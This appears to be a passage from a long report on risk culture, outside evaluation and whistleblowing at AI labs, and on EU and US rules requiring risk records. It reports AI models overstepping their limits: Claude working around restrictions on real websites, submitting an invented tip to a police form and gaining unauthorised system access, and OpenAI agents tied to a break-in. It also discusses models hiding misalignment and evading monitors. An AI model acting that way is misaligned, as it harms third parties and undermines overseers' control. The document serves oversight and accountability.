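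The revision makes the company harder to check. An investigator can compare decisions with a firm rule and identify breaches. The new policy mainly requires Anthropic to make a strong argument, and almost any decision can meet that requirement if the company also judges the argument.

### Right conclusions on weak evidence

METR tested one such argument from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

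METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Because of the review, Anthropic planned to correct the public version.

The August report also drew criticism. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on its models' limited capabilities and less on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

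METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but anyone who read only the public version would have overestimated how strong the monitoring was.

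Some invented figures show why it matters that the low rating depends on limited capabilities.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of severe hidden misalignment | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe covertly | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 40% | 40% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The safeguards and the alignment training are equally good in both columns, but the risk is eight times as high for the stronger model. The real increase would probably be larger, because a stronger model would also be better at hiding its misalignment and evading the safeguards.

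An investigator should therefore grade a conclusion and its supporting evidence separately. On many flights, NASA's managers were right that foam loss would not destroy the shuttle, and each safe landing made their reasoning look better than it was. Anthropic trains stronger models every few months, so a procedure that gave the right answer in July could give the wrong one a year later.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

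On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that none of the cases involved customer data or Anthropic's internal systems.

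In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. It found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the form with an invented tip and sent it. Its instructions banned several sensitive actions but did not expressly rule out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the investigation.

Claude sent the tip in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public learned of the case on 9 October, at least ten weeks after the tip.

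The two-month figure combines the time Anthropic took to notice the tip with the time it then took to tell the police. If it took eight weeks to notice the tip and told the police the next day, its detection was poor but its escalation was good. If it noticed the next day and then waited eight weeks, staff had kept quiet about something they knew. A useful incident report would therefore give separate dates for the event, its detection, the call to the people affected and the public disclosure.

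Some of those dates are clearer for a more serious incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and Anthropic described the case publicly on 9 September. Detection took about seven months and disclosure about one month at most, so slow detection was the larger problem.

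Anthropic found the incident while preparing the files for outside review, so the review also had a benefit that did not depend on the reviewer's skill. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out lesser cases like the ones it disclosed in October.

Anthropic's response to the October cases was fairly strong. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked, and it improved its monitoring. The company called the impact minimal, which seems true of the false tip. But the tip did little harm because it went to a spam folder, and nothing Anthropic had done would have kept it from reaching a detective. Judging the incident by its impact repeats the mistake hospital staff make with near misses when they grade an event only by the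 harm it caused.

Anthropic had already played down the hacking incidents once. According to Calvin's list, it wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which had connected the tests to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. OpenAI had likewise first treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security problem. Both companies were quicker to blame the test environment than to examine the model's own tendencies.

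### Access at Anthropic and at OpenAI

Until autumn 2026, METR mostly saw what Anthropic chose to send it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

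| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Apollo has a team of six for four months; each organisation has its own focus |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, at first about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | The internal resources that each assessment needs |
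| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories; METR can dispute it publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | No veto, and no announced power to delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who pays | Donors; METR takes no payment for assessments | The same for METR; less clear for the others |

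NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out most of Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of OpenAI's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that limiting access to what each assessment needs falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the arrangement meets a separate agreement it signed at the White House.

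The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

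METR accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. This removes one obvious conflict of interest, but access may matter more than money, because an evaluator can't do the job without it. The problem is more serious for Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable now.

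### What someone inside can see

An evaluator who works in the building may hear an objection as it was first raised and see who softened it before it reached the minutes, which are all that a reader of documents sees. They can also find out whether staff know the escalation rule without looking it up, whether people go quiet when a senior manager walks in, and what happens to the next person who delays a launch. Schein thought that an investigator had to work with insiders to uncover the assumptions people never discuss, and an evaluator who spends a few months on site is much better placed to do that than one who only reads reports.

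Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo may hear similar things from OpenAI's employees but has more trouble publishing them, because it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

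This rule is reasonable for technical claims, since an employee may misremember a test result, but it works badly for evidence about culture. If four engineers tell Apollo that they stopped raising concerns because nobody listened, OpenAI is unlikely to attest to that, and there may be no document that proves it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

The measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams of evaluators as they worked. An engineer with doubts about a manager would probably not share them in front of such an observer. Staff may also behave more carefully while evaluators are around, so an embedded team should compare what it sees with messages and logs from before it arrived.

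### When evaluators start to think like their hosts

People who spend months in an organisation tend to pick up its view of what is normal. They also make friends there, and some may hope for a job. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

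*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it does not remove any bias that the ties create.

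Some rules that protect trade secrets could make this problem worse. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they deal with Anthropic on other projects. They would be the most likely to notice that their colleagues had begun to excuse things they once criticised. The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who has seen only one company cannot easily tell which of its habits are unusual. As a partial remedy, evaluators could write down on their first day which findings would alarm them, and someone who has never worked at the company could compare that list with their final report.

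METR's first major findings under its closer access to Anthropic do not suggest that it has become more lenient. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just asked the industry to slow down, although it may have pleased investors in the company's planned share sale. Anthropic's redactions were substantial. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

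The same investigation led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Based on the findings and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, after METR's findings, Anthropic could not be confident that the threshold had not been crossed.

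In its defence, Anthropic could point out that METR's headline estimate concerned a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2, that the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and that METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the analysis. But Anthropic had also revised this threshold between its February and August reports, so outsiders have to check which version applied on which date. If Anthropic published a reply to METR stating what result would have crossed the threshold, outsiders could see whether it had considered the finding when it made its decision.

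## AI lab employees who took their concerns outside

Few AI lab employees talk to an embedded evaluator. Most of what the public learns about dissent inside the labs comes from people who resign, sign open letters or speak to reporters. Some complain about the company's risk culture and others about its strategy, usually that it is building powerful models too fast or shouldn't build them at all. Managers can give an objection to strategy a fair hearing and still reject it, so a resignation over strategy doesn't prove that escalation failed.

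### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources, and dissolved the team almost as soon as they had gone. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

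Leike's remark about computing power is easier to check than his remark about products, which is a claim about culture. OpenAI had named a figure for computing power and could compare it with what the team received. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so they had evidently heard the objection. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

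The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the promise unless it had also promised not to criticise them. Because of these agreements, a former employee's silence before the release was very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

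In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The New York Times summarised the insiders' complaint as "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", a phrase quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

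OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its policy on raising concerns.

### Coxon's resignation and the call for a pause

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reproduces some of the messages his colleagues then exchanged. One wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now."

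These messages suggest that Anthropic's staff felt free to share their fears with each other. Sharing them in a group chat counts as escalation only if someone in the chat can change the decision. According to six people at the leading AI companies, some workers urged top executives to pause development after Coxon's posts appeared. Researchers at several labs had been meeting since July to discuss what to do, so workers may have urged a pause earlier too.

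Coxon's objection was mainly about strategy. He told an interviewer that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. He described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing", which doesn't suggest that one rejected complaint caused it.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down. The essay largely accepted Coxon's concern about pace but did not explain how Anthropic handles objections from its staff. Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

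Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

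Those are arguments about strategy, and it is a good sign that staff were having them. The same report contains two complaints closer to culture. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Assessing the second complaint requires evidence of what executives had read or heard, because an executive can be well informed and still disagree with staff.

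OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Mills does not give the share of staff who held each view, and two dozen sources could not establish it.

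### Robinson on OpenAI's culture of speed

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

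Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his explanation that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence find humility difficult and start from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. If he is right, a company can prevent staff from challenging its decisions by leaving them no time to do so, even if it threatens no one.

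Robinson also attacked the strategy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in steps and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

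The method works well if the company notices each failure and can recover from it. Robinson worries about an irreversible loss of control, after which there might be no chance to apply the lesson. He therefore wanted AI labs to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports" (quoted in People Matters), with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which supports this, but holding back one model does not show whether staff had enough time to review the others. Robinson's job put him in a good position to judge that. His case would be even stronger with a dated example, from one of those 12 launches, of a manager refusing a request for more time.

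### Warnings that OpenAI's leaders received

The best evidence that an internal route failed comes from two OpenAI employees who e-mailed top executives months before the July break-in, worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from late September, the executives responded that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security protocols.

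The employees gave a specific warning to people who could act on it, and they appear to have been right. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for cheating and deception had not covered the tests involved in the break-in. The executives reportedly responded about the schedule without explaining why the existing monitoring was good enough. Unlike Columbia's engineers, these employees got their concern to top executives, so better escalation alone would not have helped them.

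The New York Times saw messages from the exchange, but their full text and exact dates are not public. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects.

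In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company said it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The recent actions may show that, but if the former employees are right, the response took more than three years. Board minutes could show whether directors had asked for fixes earlier.

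### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the three allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats.

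The researchers denied breaking any rules. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that until the previous week they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed about his outside work and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three worried that their dismissal had left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were.

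OpenAI responded on 9 October with a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, including a breach that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details of the breach, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

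Even a justified dismissal can reduce psychological safety, because employees respond to what they think happened. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators, as the three dismissed researchers requested. They had also worried that the company would use their case to justify dropping those evaluators, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three others.

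### The channels companies say they have

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight AI companies on their safety practices. Its company survey included 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared details of their whistleblower policies in their answers, and Anthropic promised to publish a version soon. The index recommended that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud establish and publish such a policy. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing. The other five companies got a D or D+.

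These answers are mostly evidence of what the rules are. The Future of Life Institute assesses a company's reporting culture and track record separately from the quality of its policy, which is sensible because a company can have a good policy that nobody dares to use. There is little public evidence about how employees use reporting channels, even for Anthropic's anonymous route to its Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's procedure for flagging misbehaving models.

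Outside security researchers have had mixed results with OpenAI's formal channels. Patrick Wardle told the New York Times that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in the company's official programme until he contacted friends there and the head of information security directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. An employee who knows the right people may likewise get an answer sooner than a newcomer with the same concern.

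### Two readings of open dissent

Open criticism can be a sign that speaking up is safe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and was still leading alignment work there in November. While working at OpenAI, Julie Steele said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Korbak and colleagues. This is a large change from 2024, when people then working at OpenAI signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously.

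The other reading is that people take concerns outside because their employers don't act on concerns raised internally. The e-mails about monitoring support this reading, as does the formation of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Workers would have less need of collective pressure if they expected managers to keep those commitments.

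Both readings can be true of the same company. Managers at Commonwealth Bank felt safe raising problems, but the bank took years to fix them. The evidence from OpenAI fits that pattern until October 2026, when the dismissals made it less certain that staff still felt safe. Too little evidence exists about how Anthropic answered individual complaints to say whether it fits the pattern.

A dated complaint and the response to it would help to tell the two interpretations apart. In this invented example, an engineer at each of two labs makes the same complaint and later resigns.

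| Date | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Engineer reports that no monitor covers a hacking test | Engineer reports that no monitor covers a hacking test |
| 5 March | Head of testing postpones the next run and assigns someone to add a monitor | Manager replies that the launch date cannot move |
| 12 March | Test resumes with the monitor, after the engineer has checked it | Test continues without a monitor |
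| 20 June | Engineer resigns and publishes an essay calling for a pause | Engineer resigns and publishes an essay calling for a pause |

The public sees only the essays, which could be almost identical. Lab A handled the complaint well and lost an employee over strategy, while Lab B ignored a risk it could have reduced. But Lab B's refusal would have been reasonable if the manager had explained that another team was already monitoring the test, and the engineer could confirm it.

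Another reason the number of public resignations is a poor guide is that people who leave are not a typical sample of staff. Suppose 40 employees at one company raise serious concerns and managers resolve 36 of them, while at another company 8 employees do so and managers resolve 4. If everyone with an unresolved concern resigns and publishes an essay, outsiders see four essays from each company, although the first resolved 90 per cent of the concerns and the second only half.

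Employees who stay are not typical either. Some are satisfied, but others may keep quiet to protect their shares or careers, or because they think they can do more good inside. The investigators at Commonwealth Bank partly avoided this problem by choosing managers at random for their focus groups. An evaluator at an AI lab could also choose people at random and ask each of them about the last safety concern they raised, who answered it and what changed.

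## European and American rules that ask AI labs for evidence of risk culture

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists anonymous surveys of staff about their safety concerns among the signs of a healthy risk culture. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code, and California and New York have passed laws that require some of the same records.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose most advanced models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. These companies must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs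 will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by other means. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

By September 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not signed.

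### Who answers for the risk

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides systemic risk management into four responsibilities, which closely resemble the three lines of defence with the board above them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
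| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, assessing risks and checking that the measures work | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

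An executive who both monitored risk and ran product development would be checking their own work. If a test went badly, they would have to delay their own launch, which would give them a reason to accept a weak explanation of the result.

The Code does not strictly require this separation. It presumes that a company with the whole arrangement it sets out as a model has met Measure 8.1. A company with a different structure would have to show in some other way that its responsibilities are clear. Smaller companies need an executive to monitor risk, but that person may have other jobs.

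Under Measure 8.2, boards and executives must also oversee whether the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A record of computing time requested and received would be useful evidence, and could have been used to check Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI.

### Seven indicators of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what one looks like. These examples largely overlap with the Financial Stability Board's four indicators for banks, but include more about whistleblowing. The Code does not specify which records would support each example, so those in the second column are suggestions.

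| Indicator | Record that could support it |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Dated messages and recordings of staff meetings, including what leaders said when a launch was late |
| People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Review minutes and decision logs with objections, replies and changed decisions |
| Staff who assess risk have suitable incentives and enough independence | Pay and promotion decisions, and a record of who made them |
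| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The full questions and results, with response rates for each team |
| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on their reports | A log with the date of each report, the reply and the action |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the dated notices |
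| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Later appraisals, pay and departures of people who reported |

Because these are only examples, a signatory could lack several of them and still argue that it promotes a healthy culture. Some are also much stronger evidence than others. One e-mail a year from a lawyer is enough to meet the sixth, while meeting the fifth depends on what managers did with each report.

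Survey results need particular care. A single company-wide figure would have hidden the gap in trust between senior and middle managers at Commonwealth Bank.

The wording on retaliation covers a person "publishing or providing information" to the competent authorities, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. It is unclear whether it also protects someone who goes to a journalist or an outside safety group. This could matter in practice, because OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside group.

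### Records of decisions and incidents

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and reduction of systemic risk, and show them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. If a signatory relies on a best practice or a new method of its own, it must also keep a justification for that choice.

This falls well short of a decision log. The Code doesn't require a record of the options, the objections or who made the decision, so a company could comply with little more than a list of outcomes. The company also doesn't have to keep the information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A record compiled two years later can easily reflect hindsight, which was one problem with OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update.

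The rules on serious incidents are much more exact. The deadline for a first report depends on what the model helped to cause, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
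| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects a link to its model. The first report gives the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root causes and any related patterns, such as near misses.

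Surprisingly, the list requires a company to give the start and end dates of the incident but not the date when it first noticed something wrong, although the chain of events may reveal it. Without that date, the AI Office can't tell slow detection from slow escalation, as with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

If the Code applied to models in testing, OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face break-in was due by 25 July 2026, five days after it linked its agents to the attack. The warnings of May and June would not have needed separate reports, because they had not yet led to serious harm. But a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework if it suggests that the risk from one of its models is no longer acceptable. OpenAI would have had to decide whether agents reaching the internet without permission met that test.

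Companies must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. They must keep technical documents, such as descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The ten-year rule appears directly after the list of technical documents, and the rules set no separate period for records of key decisions. An investigator may therefore find it easier to learn how a company tested an old model than why the company released it.

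### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

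| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Internal channel for concerns | Developers must offer an anonymous one | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from gagging rules and retaliation | No protection in the Act itself |
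| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

It isn't always clear which companies these laws cover, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could use public information to identify only xAI and OpenAI as developers under the California law, and only OpenAI as a large developer. New York expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

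California does more for employees. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that a company may not use a policy or contract to stop staff disclosing a catastrophic risk. An employee with reasonable cause for concern can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them or an authorised investigator, but the list does not include journalists or outside safety groups. The bill already included an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the protections but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights at work.

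MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's lawmakers dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits during negotiations. An Illinois law will require independent audits from the start of 2027.

However, New York's regulator will see more of what happens before release. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers can still weaken the promises in their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days.

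The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Dated internal records could therefore become important evidence. For example, if a company announced that it had tested all its safeguards, the attorney general could look for records of what its executives had read before the announcement.

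New York's reporting deadline is short, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack and would easily fit the European list, but OpenAI would have had ample room to dispute whether it met New York's definition.

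### What companies have promised in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 per cent for any subject it did not mention, and a phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

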